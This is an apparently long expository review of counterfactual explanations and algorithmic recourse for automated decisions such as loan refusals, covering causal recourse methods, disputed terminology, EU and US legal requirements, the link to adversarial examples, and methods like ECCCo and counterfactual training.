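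The builder also has to decide whether an action adds to an existing mechanism or replaces it. Suppose the applicant gets a pay rise of $5,000 and borrows $2,500 from family. If the usual saving continues, the balance grows by $1,500 from the pay rise and $2,500 from the loan, to $29,000, and the score is exactly $225,000. But if the model treats the borrowing as an intervention that fixes the balance at $27,500, the saving stops and the score is only $217,500. Karimi and colleagues support both kinds of action, and note that telling people to abandon their saving habits would be unwise. Replacing the mechanism is realistic in other cases, such as using a greenhouse, which can cancel the effect of altitude on temperature.

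Causal models can also represent features that people cannot change directly but that may change as a result of their actions. Nobody can choose a better credit score, for example, but it may improve as their savings grow. A simple action set can only forbid a change in credit score or treat it as something the person can choose.

This realism makes the search harder. Beretta notes that the problem is at least as complex as finding the best counterfactual. The search has to cover which features to act on as well as how much to change each one, and ten actionable features give more than a thousand combinations.

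### The German credit experiment

Karimi and colleagues compared the two kinds of advice on German credit data with four features. They treated gender as immutable and allowed age only to increase. People could change the amount of credit, but the repayment period could change only as a consequence of other changes. In the assumed causal graph, gender and age affect the amount, and the amount affects the repayment period. The researchers fitted the equations by linear regression.

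A 32-year-old man had $1,938 of credit over 24 months, and the model classed him as a risky customer. The earlier approach advised him to wait six years. The causal method advised him to wait one year and take $800 less credit, which would also shorten the repayment period to 22 months. By the researchers' measure, the causal advice required 42% less effort. Across 50 people classed as risky, the earlier approach's advice required 39% more effort on average than the causal advice when the model was a logistic regression, and 65% more when it was a decision tree.

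The proof already shows that the causal method cannot do worse when the causal model is correct, so the direction of this result was never in doubt. The experiment adds an estimate of the size of the saving, but only for a causal model that the researchers assumed. They used that same model to judge both methods, rather than observing people who followed the advice.

### Doing without a causal model

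Karimi and colleagues call the need for a true causal model their main limitation, since people rarely have one. Wachter and colleagues had already given this as a reason to do without causal models. Besides arguing that errors in a person's records are independent of one another, they pointed out that accurate causal models are hard to build and explain. One of their experiments used a network that predicted diabetes risk in women of Pima heritage from eight features. They thought that modelling how age, body mass index and number of pregnancies affect one another, and then explaining this to a lay person, would be extremely challenging for an organisation and might also be irrelevant.

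Wachter and colleagues found that the network would have given one woman a risk score of 0.51 if her insulin level two hours into a test had been 154.3, which is true with or without a causal model. But she cannot simply choose an insulin level, and whatever she does to change it may also affect her weight or glucose. They accept that doctors choosing a treatment might benefit from counterfactuals based on an accurate causal model.

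Karimi and colleagues reply that advice given without a causal model still relies on the causal assumption that the features do not affect one another or that people can hold them fixed without effort. They worry that this gives a false sense of security. Their reply is convincing for advice but does not apply to audits, because an auditor changes only the model's inputs, not anyone's circumstances. Karimi and colleagues agree that counterfactual explanations are useful for audits, though they would prefer to call them "contrastive".

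### Advice when the equations are unknown

Karimi, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2020) prove in *Algorithmic recourse under imperfect causal knowledge* that if the changed features have descendants, nobody can in general guarantee recourse without the true equations. This holds for any amount or type of data, even from randomised experiments.

Plečko and colleagues give a pair of equations that shows why. Suppose a lender requires a test score of at least 1. Scores follow a bell curve centered on 0 for people who haven't taken a training course, and the same curve centered on 1 for people who have. An applicant who hasn't taken the course scores 0.5. Under the first equation, the course adds one point to everyone's score, so the applicant would reach 1.5 and get the loan. Under the second, it also reverses people's positions, so someone half a point above average without the course is half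 a point below average with it. The applicant would stay at 0.5. Both equations predict the same distribution of scores for each group, so no survey or trial could tell them apart. Doing so would require seeing the same person with and without the course at the same moment.

A complete reversal is far-fetched, but a course that helps weak students more than strong ones is not, and it raises the same difficulty.

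Karimi and colleagues respond by looking for actions that will probably work. Their first method assumes that the unobserved factors follow a bell curve and are added to the rest of each equation. It averages over the equations that could have produced the data. Their second method assumes nothing about the form of the equations and estimates an action's average effect on people who match the individual on the features that the action cannot affect. Both methods can include a safety margin that grows with uncertainty about the result.

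In the loan example, the second method would ignore some information about the applicant. A pay rise affects the balance, so the method could not use the current balance to find similar people and would compare the applicant with everyone. At a salary of $90,000, the usual balance is $27,000, which gives a score of exactly $225,000, so about half the people on that salary would qualify. For a 95% chance of qualifying, the applicant would need a salary of about $98,000. The answer was $85,000 when calculated with the true equation and the applicant's own extra $2,500.

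The researchers tested these methods on an artificial population with seven features, modelled on the German credit data. They wrote the equations themselves, so they could check whether each recommendation would have worked. When a linear logistic regression made the lending decisions, the results were as follows.

| How the method treats the equations | Recommendations that worked | Average cost (% of feature range) |
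|---|---|---|
| Knows the true equations | 100% | 15.8 |
| Fits straight lines | 19% | 15.4 |
| Fits flexible curves | 41% | 15.6 |
| Averages over possible equations | 100% | 18.0 |
| Uses the average effect on similar people | 94% | 23.7 |

The two methods that relied on a single fitted model recommended slightly less effort than was needed, and most of their recommendations failed. The lowest-effort action takes a person only as far as the decision boundary, so a small error in the equations can leave them just short. Averaging over possible equations made the recommendations reliable, but they required about 14% more effort than if the equations had been known perfectly. The differences were smaller for other lending models. With a random forest, even the straight-line method succeeded 94% of the time.

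These results weaken the objection that causal advice is useless without the exact equations. They don't remove it, because every method in the comparison had the correct causal graph, and no hidden factor affected more than one feature.

### When circumstances change between attempts

The three steps also assume that a person's unobserved factors will be the same at the second attempt. Plečko and colleagues question this with another exam, in which

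score = attendance + 2 × ability − stress + sleep.

Attendance is 1 for students who go to office hours and 0 for those who don't, and the pass mark is 1. A student who did not attend scores 0. The three steps hold ability, stress and sleep fixed, so attending would raise the score to 1 and the student would certainly pass. But stress and sleep may well be different two weeks later. If only ability stays the same, the chance of passing is one half.

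The loan applicant's chances could be worse, because the $10,000 pay rise gets them to the threshold only if they keep their extra $2,500, and an unusually high balance tends to fall back towards the usual level. If the correlation between the personal term now and at the next application is two-thirds, as it is between the unobserved parts of the two exam scores, the chance of approval is only about 33%, even though the recommended pay rise was calculated to be exactly enough.

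Records that show each person only once are not enough to estimate the strength of this correlation. Plečko and colleagues suggest trying a range of values, or estimating it from records of the same people before and after they act. Such records can also be used to check whether circumstances have changed systematically, for instance because students are more stressed before a resit. In a test on artificial credit data, 500 before-and-after records and 5,000 ordinary ones were enough to detect such a change. Following refused applicants over time, as Barocas and colleagues propose, would provide the necessary data, but the lender would still have to allow for differences between the applicants who managed to act and those who did not.

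### When the causal graph is uncertain

Recent work on recourse often starts from a causal model. *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (2025) states that estimating the effects of applicants' actions requires one. In *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse*, Avasarala, Gupta and colleagues (2026) use a causal graph, which someone has to supply, to study whether advice also makes people better at repaying loans.

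One option is to learn the causal structure from data. *FCx* (Markou, Kalogeraki and Gunopulos, 2026) combines rules from experts, such as that a person who gains a higher qualification must also get older, with links that the PC algorithm finds in the data. The algorithm starts with a link between every pair of features, removes the link between any two that are statistically independent given other features, and then works out the direction of the remaining links where it can. FCx penalises counterfactuals in which linked features don't vary together or unlinked features do.

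This should make the profiles more coherent, but it falls short of causal advice because the method still returns a profile rather than an action. Its penalty for learned links depends on whether two features vary together, so the penalty is the same whichever one is the cause. Karimi and colleagues had raised a related objection to an earlier method by Mahajan, Tan and Sharma, which penalised departures from the causal equations. Such a penalty discourages people from acting directly on any feature that has causes. Borrowing money to increase a bank balance, for example, would count as a violation.

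Data often fit several causal graphs equally well. The PC algorithm, given only salaries and balances, could find the link between them but not its direction. *Robust Recourse under Causal Graph Ambiguity* (2026) therefore works out how an action would affect the person under each candidate graph, and looks for an action that succeeds under all of them. The method also allows for uncertainty in the equations, and can relax the requirement by giving some graphs more weight than others.

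For the loan applicant, saving $5,000 passes this test. It reaches the threshold if salary affects the balance, and does at least as well if a larger balance somehow leads to a higher salary. The $10,000 pay rise fails because it works only if salary affects the balance. An applicant who cannot save anything from their present salary would need a $25,000 rise to reach the threshold under both graphs, the same rise that a method with no causal model would recommend.

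## How the term is used in papers, benchmarks and law

Advocates of the closest, plausible, actionable and causal approaches use the same terms but often mean different things by them. Artelt, Visser and Hammer (2022), in *Model Agnostic Local Explanations of Reject*, define the closest counterfactual and call it by that name. They add that this definition ignores plausibility and actionability, and that it is not always clear which type people mean when they talk about counterfactuals.

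Even so, the same section of their paper describes a counterfactual as a suggestion of actions, which doesn't fit their own use of the idea. They study classifiers that decline to answer when not certain enough, and use counterfactuals to explain why a classifier declined. One of their datasets comes from screening pregnant women for chromosomal abnormalities, with features such as heart rate and weight. For this dataset, a counterfactual describes the readings that would have led the classifier to give an answer. That may help the people who maintain the classifier, but it isn't advice to the woman.

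### Proximity to the input or to the data

"Proximity" usually means closeness to the factual input, as it does in *Fair Recourse for All*. Laugel, Lesot and colleagues (2019), in *Issues with post-hoc counterfactual explanations*, use the word for closeness to real data. They look for the nearest real case that the model correctly assigns to the counterfactual's class, and define

proximity = distance from the counterfactual to that case ÷ distance from that case to its own nearest neighbour in the class.

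A score of about 1 or less means that the counterfactual is as close to real data as real cases are to one another. In a test on iris flowers, two methods explained the prediction for the same flower with counterfactuals that scored 0.82 and 12.98. The method that produced the 12.98 usually did better, with 87% of its counterfactuals scoring between 0 and 3.

Lower is better on both measures, so a reader could easily mistake one for the other. In the loan example, with amounts in thousands of dollars, the closest counterfactual under unweighted L1 is a balance of 30, at a distance of 5 from the applicant. Suppose the accepted customer nearest to that profile is 6 away from it and 2 away from another accepted customer. Laugel and colleagues' proximity is then 6/2 = 3. A second profile, with a salary of 85 and a balance of 28, is 13 away from the applicant. If its nearest accepted customer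 is 1 away and also has an accepted neighbour 2 away, its proximity is 1/2 = 0.5. In a column headed "proximity", the first profile would therefore rank better if the column listed distance from the applicant (5 against 13), but worse if it listed Laugel and colleagues' measure (3 against 0.5).

Laugel and colleagues point out that their score is a version of the Local Outlier Factor, a standard test for unusual data points. *If Only We Had Better Counterfactual Explanations* (Keane, Kenny and colleagues, 2021) surveys 100 methods and recommends the same test. It discusses the test under "coverage", its term for how reliably a method gives good explanations, and uses "proximity" for distance from the input.

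The German research centre DFKI avoids the ambiguity in its catalogue of metrics by writing "proximity to the training data", but its entry still covers several measurements. Some researchers measure the distance to the nearest real cases of any class, some to cases in the counterfactual's class, and others to cases in the original input's class. The last two can conflict, since a profile close to many accepted customers may be far from everyone the bank has refused.

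### Plausible, actionable and feasible

Keane and colleagues found four meanings of "plausible" in the papers they surveyed. A counterfactual could be called plausible because it was close to the input and the decision boundary, changed the right features (such as ones a person can change), fit the distribution of the data, or came from the training data. If closeness is enough, every closest counterfactual is plausible by definition, which leaves unanswered the objection that some of them describe impossible people.

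Keane and colleagues also object to how researchers support such claims. A method designed to generate inputs from within the data distribution counts as plausible because a test confirms that its outputs are within that distribution. This is circular unless someone has shown that people find such inputs believable, and only 21% of the methods had been tested with users. They also knew of no rating study showing that people find closer counterfactuals more plausible. A house with 2.312 rooms is very close to a house with two, but it makes no sense. Nobody had established how many of the right features a counterfactual needs to change before people find it plausible.

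One of their examples, an EEG (a recording of electrical activity in the brain), shows how far these meanings can diverge. A real recording from the other class was at an L1 distance of 38.29 from the input. A method like Wachter and colleagues' produced an artificial one only 3.88 away, but a spike made it an outlier. The artificial recording is plausible in the sense of being close to the input, and the real one in the sense of being typical of the data. Keane and colleagues doubted that users would find either plausible.

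Papers disagree more directly about "actionable". Ustun and colleagues call a change actionable if the action set permits it. Poyiadzi and colleagues, who developed FACE, call one counterfactual more actionable than another because a path through dense data leads to it. They fault Ustun and colleagues' tool for ignoring dense regions and the paths between them, and claim that FACE, unlike the tools they compare it with, produces counterfactuals that are both feasible and actionable. But FACE accounts for what a person can change only if the user forbids certain steps, and they say in a footnote that knowing what a person can change is essential for a useful counterfactual. Without those restrictions, FACE could suggest that an applicant become younger if the path there runs through dense data.

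Much of this dispute is about what "actionable" means. Each method can fail the other's definition without failing its own. The substantive question is whether a trail of similar customers or an expert's list of permitted changes is better evidence of what an applicant can do, though neither is good enough alone.

Amgoud and Cooper (2026) use "feasible" in yet another sense. They call an explanation feasible if it consists only of facts about the actual input, whereas Karimi and colleagues call an action feasible if the person can perform it. "If your balance had not been $25,000" meets Amgoud and Cooper's condition, although it would be false as an explanation of the refusal, because the bank would also refuse someone with less. "If your balance had been $30,000" is infeasible in their sense, even if the applicant could easily act on it, because $30,000 is not a fact about the applicant.

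Amgoud and Cooper base their definition on a distinction between two forms of counterfactual, which they illustrate with a classifier that chooses a day out from the temperature and a friend's favourite activity. On hot days it always picks the beach, so "If it had not been hot, the choice would have been different" is true for any other temperature. They call this a necessary reason. On a freezing day with a friend who likes reading, the classifier picks the cinema. If the friend had liked skiing, it would have picked the mountain. This is the weakest sort of sufficient reason because it holds for that particular day but not in general. On a mild day, the classifier picks the cinema even if the friend likes skiing.

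Amgoud and Cooper distinguish five types and show that nearly every existing method produces this weakest one. By their definition, closest, plausible and actionable counterfactuals all belong to it. They think necessary reasons suit people better because these reasons are shorter, but many decisions have none. The loan refusal has none because the applicant could change either figure, or both, and still be refused.

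### Explanations and recommendations

Karimi and colleagues propose terms that would prevent some of this confusion. They call the profile that would have got the loan a "contrastive explanation", and the actions that would lead to such a profile a "consequential recommendation". Both are counterfactual because they concern something that did not happen, so a reader can't tell from that word alone which one a paper offers.

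But their own formula for the "nearest" contrastive explanation is limited to inputs that resemble the training data. They also call the results "counterfactual explanations", although the formula finds the closest plausible counterfactual. Artelt and colleagues impose no such limit. Two papers could therefore report different "nearest" counterfactuals for the same loan applicant, and both calculations would be correct.

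Karimi and colleagues also warn against using distance and cost interchangeably. Distance is usually the same in both directions, but cost may not be, since spending $500 is easier than saving it. More effort can also achieve less. In another of their examples, someone who takes more than the recommended dose of a medicine may still have a headache, while someone who takes the right dose recovers.

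### How the definitions affect comparisons

A method built to find one kind of counterfactual often scores worse than other methods when researchers test it on another kind. Suppose the loan applicant can get a pay rise but cannot save any more, and three methods each return one valid counterfactual. Plausibility is the number of standard deviations between the counterfactual's balance and the usual balance for its salary, so a lower number is better.

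| What the method aims for | Salary ($000) | Balance ($000) | L1 distance | Standard deviations from usual balance | Can the applicant do it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closeness | 75 | 30 | 5 | 3 | no |
| Plausibility | 85 | 28 | 13 | 1 | no |
| Actionability | 100 | 25 | 25 | 2 | yes |

Each method ranks first on the measure it was designed for. If a benchmark averages the ranks on all three measures, the method designed for plausibility comes first with an average rank of 1.83, ahead of 2.00 for actionability and 2.17 for closeness. The two methods that fail on actionability tie for second and third place on that measure, so each gets 2.5. Adding sparsity as a fourth measure puts the actionable method first with 1.88, because it changes only one feature. Adding L2 distance as a fifth puts the method designed for closeness first with 1.80, although the three counterfactuals are still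 the same.

Brughmans and colleagues found that rankings by different distance measures largely agree, so a benchmark that includes several of these measures in effect counts closeness several times.

The standard benchmark that Keane and colleagues propose would also favour some kinds of counterfactual over others. It measures proximity, sparsity, coverage and relative distance. For coverage, they roughly define a good counterfactual as one that changes at most three features. A plausible counterfactual that changes four related features together would count as a failure, even if it described an ordinary person. Relative distance is the average distance to a method's counterfactuals divided by the average distance to the nearest real cases of the other class. FACE returns only real cases, so it can hardly score better than 1.

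None of the four measures tests actionability. Keane and colleagues acknowledge this gap and explain that any such measure would require researchers to agree, for each dataset, on which features people can change, and perhaps on a causal model as well. Until they do, a method that forbids impossible changes will score worse on distance, and the benchmark will not measure its gain in actionability.

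A similar mismatch affects a test by Artelt and colleagues. They added noise to a random 30% of the features, took the cases that the classifier then declined to answer, and counted how many of the disturbed features each explanation identified. On wine data with 13 features, and with one of their classifiers, counterfactuals identified 28% of the disturbed features and a list of important features identified 53%. The test rewarded complete lists, but a sparse counterfactual describes only a change that would have been enough. Their counterfactuals usually changed only one or two features, so they could not have identified all four or so disturbed ones. Artelt and colleagues give this as one of two reasons for the low scores.

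### What the EU's highest court decided

Researchers often cite European law in support of counterfactual explanations. Poyiadzi and colleagues write that others have judged such explanations to satisfy the right to explanation under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. Karimi and colleagues mention the argument that the GDPR makes explanations and recommendations necessary.

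The most relevant decision so far is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone operator had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had rated her a poor risk in an automated assessment. The GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions. The agency told her it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight, and the information it sent her suggested her credit standing was very good. An Austrian court asked the Court of Justice what she was entitled to know.

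The Court held that the agency must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied, in a way that lets her understand which of her data it used. Sending her a complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The Court added that the Austrian court "could, inter alia, find" it sufficiently transparent and intelligible to tell her the extent to which a variation in her data would have led to a different result.

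That sentence permits counterfactual information but does not require it, and the formal ruling at the end of the judgment leaves it out. The sentence concerns a change in the data and its effect on the result, so any valid counterfactual seems to fit, whether or not the change is small, realistic or within the woman's power. It does not require a causal model of her life. The word "extent" may even cover information that gives no alternative profile, such as telling the loan applicant that each extra dollar of savings counts five times as much as a dollar of salary.

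The Court of Justice of the European Union held that the main purpose of this right is to let people express their point of view on an automated decision and contest it. That purpose covers two of Wachter and colleagues' three aims, understanding a decision and contesting it, but not the third, getting a better result next time. The judgment therefore gives some support to counterfactual explanations, but it doesn't support the idea that companies must recommend actions.

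An actionable counterfactual may be the wrong kind for someone who wants to contest a decision. An expert appointed by the Austrian court thought the agency should disclose the data it had processed, such as the woman's date of birth, address and sex. As with the law students' race, a counterfactual restricted to things she could change would have hidden any effect of her age. A closest counterfactual without that restriction suits this purpose better, but it could still change one feature and reveal nothing about the others. The safest reading is probably that a company should list the data it used and add counterfactuals to show how those data affected the decision.

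The Court also addressed error checking and trade secrets. People who want to check their records for errors don't need a counterfactual, because they have a separate right of access to their data. A company that considers the information a trade secret must give it to the supervisory authority or a court, which then weighs the interests on both sides, rather than simply refuse to provide it.

### The AI Act and American credit notices

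Article 86 of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, creates another right to an explanation. It applies when an organisation bases a decision about someone on the output of certain high-risk systems, and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. According to the text in Prighter's *Chapter 9 (Art. 72 — 94)*, the person can ask for clear and meaningful explanations of the system's role and of "the main elements of the decision taken".

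That wording doesn't mention what would have led to another result. A bank could perhaps comply by telling the applicant that software had calculated a score from their salary and savings, that the score was too low, and that an employee had followed the software's recommendation. A counterfactual might make this explanation clearer, but it could not replace the description of the system's role.

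It is unclear whether the right in Article 86 applies yet. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86* gives the original starting date as 2 August 2026. A week before that date, an amending regulation came into force that postponed the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, including those for credit assessment, to 2 December 2027, as the National Law Review reports. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* notes that the general starting date did not change, only the dates for individual obligations and categories of system. Article 86 is among the Act's remedies, which suggests that it may already apply, but it concerns decisions based on the systems whose rules were postponed, which suggests that it may not. In December 2026, a refused applicant has a firmer basis for seeking an explanation in the GDPR, at least if the decision was fully automated.

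In the United States, a lender who refuses credit must send an adverse action notice with the principal reason for the refusal, as Ustun and colleagues explain in a 2019 paper. If the reason is "Your savings are too low", the applicant still doesn't know how much they would need. The counterfactual "With $30,000 in savings, you would have got the loan" gives the amount, but it doesn't establish that savings were the principal reason, since a higher salary would also have been enough. Ustun and colleagues would add flipsets (lists of changes that would reverse the decision) to these notices, but these could only accompany the stated reason, not replace it.

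### What an author has to state

Much of the confusion would disappear if authors stated the desired output, the distance or cost, the constraints, the causal assumptions and the purpose. The table lists these for two counterfactuals from the loan example, one for an auditor examining the bank's model and one for an applicant who cannot save any more of their current salary.

| What to state | For the auditor | For the applicant |
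|---|---|---|
| Desired output | loan granted | loan granted |
| Distance or cost | L1 distance, unweighted | size of the pay rise |
| Constraints | none | only the salary can change directly |
| Causal assumptions | none, since only the model's input changes | savings grow by 30 cents for each extra dollar of salary |
| Purpose | find the nearest point on the decision boundary | get the loan next time |
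| Counterfactual | balance of $30,000 | salary of $85,000, which raises the balance to $28,000 |

Without the upper rows, the last row looks like a disagreement about what the applicant lacked.

Some of these items need more detail than authors usually give. "A different result" fully describes the desired output only if there are two possible results. For the classifier that chooses a day out, "not the cinema" could mean the beach or the mountain. For a plausibility constraint, authors should state the test and the threshold. An actionability constraint may need conditions as well as a list of features. Karimi and colleagues give the example of a patient who can have heart surgery only after medication has brought their blood pressure under control. Advice given without a causal model still rests on causal assumptions, which the author should state.

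Authors most often leave out the purpose of the explanation, perhaps because it doesn't appear in the formula. But the purpose determines whether the other choices make sense, because constraints that suit an explanation for an applicant would spoil an audit.

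## Whether plausibility hides what the model does

Much of the argument over plausible counterfactuals is about definitions, but even when everyone defines their terms, they still disagree about whether plausibility hides what the model does. Some models change their output when the input changes in a way that would mean nothing to a person. The closest counterfactual is likely to expose this weakness. A plausible counterfactual may describe a realistic case instead, which makes the model look more sensible than it is. Advocates of plausibility reply that a meaningless change explains nothing to the person who receives the explanation.

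Suppose a second bank uses the same lending rule as the first, but its software also approves anyone who reports a household of zero people. The loan applicant lives alone, and one person fewer counts as a distance of 1, so the closest counterfactual at this bank is "If nobody had lived in your household, you would have got the loan." No customer has a household of zero, so any reasonable plausibility test excludes that profile. With a limit of two standard deviations, both banks would tell the applicant to aim for a salary of $80,000 and a balance of $29,000. The applicant would much prefer this explanation, but the second bank's engineers could read thousands like it without discovering the fault.

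### The same search as an adversarial attack

Researchers had found faults of this kind in image classifiers before Wachter and colleagues wrote about counterfactual explanations. An adversarial example is an input altered slightly so that a model gets it wrong, often in ways too faint for people to notice. *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples* (Freiesleben, 2020) lists well-known cases, including a 3D-printed turtle that was classified as a rifle.

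DeepFool, a method for producing adversarial examples, looks for the smallest change to an image that alters its class. Wachter and colleagues called this "a counterfactual by a different name", because with the right distance function, searching for an adversarial example is the same as searching for a counterfactual. They noted that in practice attacks tend to make tiny changes to many pixels, whereas a readable explanation changes only a few features. The altered images also seem to lie slightly outside the space of real images. Wachter and colleagues therefore thought that counterfactuals could not reliably explain image classifiers until researchers could better characterise that space.

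Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, worked out how close the two kinds of solution are. They assume that the model's score is linear near the input:

f(x) = w · x + b.

Here w lists the weights of the features, b is a constant, and the decision boundary lies where f(x) = 0. In the loan example, with amounts in thousands of dollars, this becomes

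f(x) = salary + 5 × balance − 225,

so w is (1, 5) and the applicant's score is −25.

The shortest step to a straight boundary meets it at a right angle, which means moving in the direction of w. DeepFool takes this step:

change = −f(x₀) ÷ |w|² × w.

|w|² is the sum of the squared weights, here 1 + 25 = 26. The change is 25/26 × (1, 5), or about $960 more in salary and $4,810 more in savings. This change also gives the applicant's closest counterfactual under unweighted L2 distance.

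Pawelczyk and colleagues' version of Wachter and colleagues' method minimises

f(x)² + λ × |x − x₀|²,

where λ now multiplies the distance, not the gap between the outputs. The solution is

change = −f(x₀) ÷ (|w|² + λ) × w.

The formula differs from DeepFool's only in the λ. With λ at 1, the applicant needs about $930 more in salary and $4,630 more in savings, which is about $180 away from DeepFool's answer. The two answers converge as λ approaches 0. The paper gives a different value at which they should coincide, but that value does not follow from its formula. The gap is also proportional to the applicant's shortfall, so someone $2,500 short on the bank's scale, a tenth of this applicant's shortfall, would get two answers about $18 apart.

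Pawelczyk and colleagues prove upper bounds on such gaps, and the bounds held in their tests on income, bail and German credit data. But the bounds can be very loose. In the loan example with λ = 1, the DeepFool bound allows a gap of about $123,000.

Their experiments are more informative. For each case, they ranked the features by how much each method changed them, then compared the rankings. On neural networks, the rankings from Wachter and colleagues' method and DeepFool had an average correlation of 0.97 for the bail data and 0.93 for the income data.

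Plausible counterfactuals still resemble adversarial examples, because some attacks also use a generative model to find realistic inputs. Pawelczyk and colleagues show that C-CHVAE, a method for generating plausible counterfactuals, solves the same problem as one of these attacks if both use the same generative model and no feature is protected. The correlations between the two were 1.00 and 0.98 on the same networks, compared with 0.63 to 0.70 between C-CHVAE and the ordinary attacks.

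### What makes a counterfactual adversarial

In *Semantics and explanation*, Browne and Swift (2020) accept that counterfactual explanations and adversarial examples are formally equivalent, and ask why only one of them seems to explain anything. They answer that the features differ in meaning, since a person can understand a change in salary but not a change in the brightness of 300 pixels. They conclude that satisfactory explanations of deep neural networks will require ways to interpret what their inner layers represent.

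Freiesleben rejects the equivalence between counterfactuals and adversarial examples because an adversarial example has to be misclassified, while a counterfactual may be classified correctly or not. For example, if a perfect image classifier is given a picture of a 3, the closest image that it classifies as a 9 really is a 9. That image is a counterfactual but not an adversarial example. Freiesleben adds a less important difference in distance. A counterfactual has to be the closest input that gets a different classification, whereas an adversarial example x′ only has to be within a set distance ε of the original input x₀. The conditions for an adversarial example are that d(x′, x₀) < ε, f(x′) ≠ f(x₀), and f(x′) is not the true label of x′.

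This also explains why the same search tends to produce adversarial examples for images and sensible advice for loan applicants. Real images fill a tiny part of the space of possible pixel values, and images of different classes are usually far apart. The nearest input with another label is probably unlike anything in the training data, so the model probably misclassifies it. Loan data have fewer features with simpler relationships, and a distance measure that favours changing few features often leaves those relationships intact.

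Under Freiesleben's definition, whether a counterfactual is adversarial depends on the correct answer, so the model alone isn't enough to decide. In one of Freiesleben's examples, a loan applicant gets approved by claiming two more pets than she has. She hasn't changed, so if the refusal was correct, it still is. Similarly, an applicant who saves another $5,000 has followed the bank's explanation, but entering the higher balance without saving the money is an attack on the bank's model, even though the model receives the same numbers.

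The definition also clarifies the case against plausibility. Misclassified counterfactuals are the most useful ones for finding a model's errors, but methods that keep to well-populated regions of the data avoid the regions where misclassification is most likely.

### Where the realism comes from

*Faithful Model Explanations through Energy-Constrained Conformal Counterfactuals* (Altmeyer, Farmanbar and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the problem with a simple network that reads handwritten digits with over 90% accuracy. The researchers took a picture of a 9 and used three methods to find a counterfactual that the network would classify as a 7. Wachter and colleagues' method produced a picture almost indistinguishable from the original 9. A method that minimises the network's uncertainty produced something like an adversarial example. Only REVISE, which uses a separate generative model, produced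 a picture that looked much like a 7. The network classified all three as sevens with high confidence, so validity gives no reason to prefer one of them as an explanation of how the network works.

REVISE trains its autoencoder on real digits without reference to the classifier, then adjusts the compressed code for the 9 until the classifier labels the rebuilt image a 7. The classifier guides this search, but the shape of the 7 comes largely from the autoencoder. REVISE could produce much the same picture for a second classifier that recognised ordinary sevens but also labelled any image with a few grey dots in one corner a 7.

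A lay person may still prefer the realistic 7. It is a correct example of an image that the network would classify as a 7, and the near-copy of the 9 would probably only confuse them. But the realistic image also suggests that the network recognises a 7 by its shape, and the near-copy is evidence against that.

### Realism only as far as the model has learned it

Altmeyer and colleagues propose that a counterfactual should be as realistic as what the model has learned about the desired class, and no more. They call a counterfactual plausible if it could have come from the true distribution of that class, p(x | y′), and faithful if it could have come from the distribution the model has learned, p_θ(x | y′), where θ denotes the model's weights.

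A classifier scores each input for each class but doesn't normally produce examples of a class, so Altmeyer and colleagues use the scores to generate samples. They define an input's energy as minus its score for the desired class, so a low energy means that the model strongly associates the input with that class. They start with random inputs and repeatedly move them towards lower energy, adding a little noise each time. A counterfactual's unfaithfulness is its average distance from these samples, and its implausibility is its average distance from real cases of the class.

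Their method, ECCCo, searches for the input that minimises

classification loss + λ₁ × distance + λ₂ × energy + λ₃ × uncertainty.

The first two terms work as in Wachter and colleagues' method. The energy term moves the counterfactual towards what the model has learned about the class. The uncertainty term uses conformal prediction, which calibrates a model on held-out cases and then lists every label that it cannot rule out for a new input. The penalty increases with the length of this list. A variant, ECCCo+, first reduces the features to a smaller number of combinations that capture most of the variation in the data.

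The researchers compared ECCCo with other methods on eight datasets. The results for Californian housing data are the most revealing because they cover both a group of ordinary neural networks and a group of joint energy models, which learn to generate realistic cases as well as to classify them. Lower numbers are better.

| Method | Ordinary networks: unfaithfulness | Ordinary networks: implausibility | Joint energy models: unfaithfulness | Joint energy models: implausibility |
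|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wachter and colleagues | 4.04 | 1.13 | 1.71 | 0.99 |
| REVISE | 3.96 | 0.58 | 1.39 | 0.59 |
| ECCCo | 3.69 | 1.94 | 1.40 | 0.69 |
| ECCCo+ | 3.88 | 1.20 | 1.28 | 0.60 |

REVISE's counterfactuals were equally plausible for ordinary networks and joint energy models, so their plausibility didn't show which kind of model had learned to represent the data realistically. ECCCo's counterfactuals were far less plausible for the ordinary networks than for the joint energy models. This is good evidence that a separate generative model, like the one REVISE uses, can hide a difference between classifiers.

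The results are weaker evidence that ECCCo is the right remedy. ECCCo minimises energy, and the faithfulness test measures distance to low-energy samples, so the test favours ECCCo. Even so, on handwritten digits ECCCo only slightly outperformed REVISE for the simpler network, with unfaithfulness of 0.243 against 0.248, and the two tied at 0.248 for a more advanced one.

Defining faithfulness by energy also has a problem. A classifier chooses between classes by comparing their scores, so adding the same amount to every class's score, even an amount that varies from input to input, would change the energies but not the outputs. Two classifiers that agree on every input could therefore have different "faithful" counterfactuals. Training gives the energy a meaning in a joint energy model, but it is less clear that the energy of an ordinary classifier describes anything the model does.

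By this measure, the closest counterfactual was the least faithful of the four in the table, although it accurately shows where a small change alters the output. ECCCo searches for an input that is typical of a class according to the model. An engineer who wants to know how easily someone could make the model misclassify an input still needs the closest counterfactual.

### Changing the model instead

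If a model has learned the data poorly, a faithful explanation will look implausible, and the obvious response is to improve the model. *Counterfactual Training*, a later paper by Altmeyer and three others, describes a way to do this during training. In each round, the method searches for counterfactuals for some of the training cases, using the current model. It then adjusts the model's weights to lower the energy of real cases in the desired class and raise the energy of the counterfactuals. As the counterfactuals come to resemble real cases, the two adjustments cancel out.

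The method also uses counterfactuals from partway through the search, before any feature has changed by more than a small preset limit. It treats these as adversarial examples and trains the model to still give them the original label. If people cannot change a feature, such as age, the method ignores differences in that feature when it compares counterfactuals with real cases. This should lead the model to rely more on other features.

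The researchers compared networks trained this way with conventionally trained ones on nine datasets, four of them synthetic. Implausibility fell by an average of 16% on one measure and 25% on the other. On the five real datasets, the first measure fell by less than 8% on average. The largest reduction they report, 90%, was on one of the two measures for a synthetic dataset of concentric circles.

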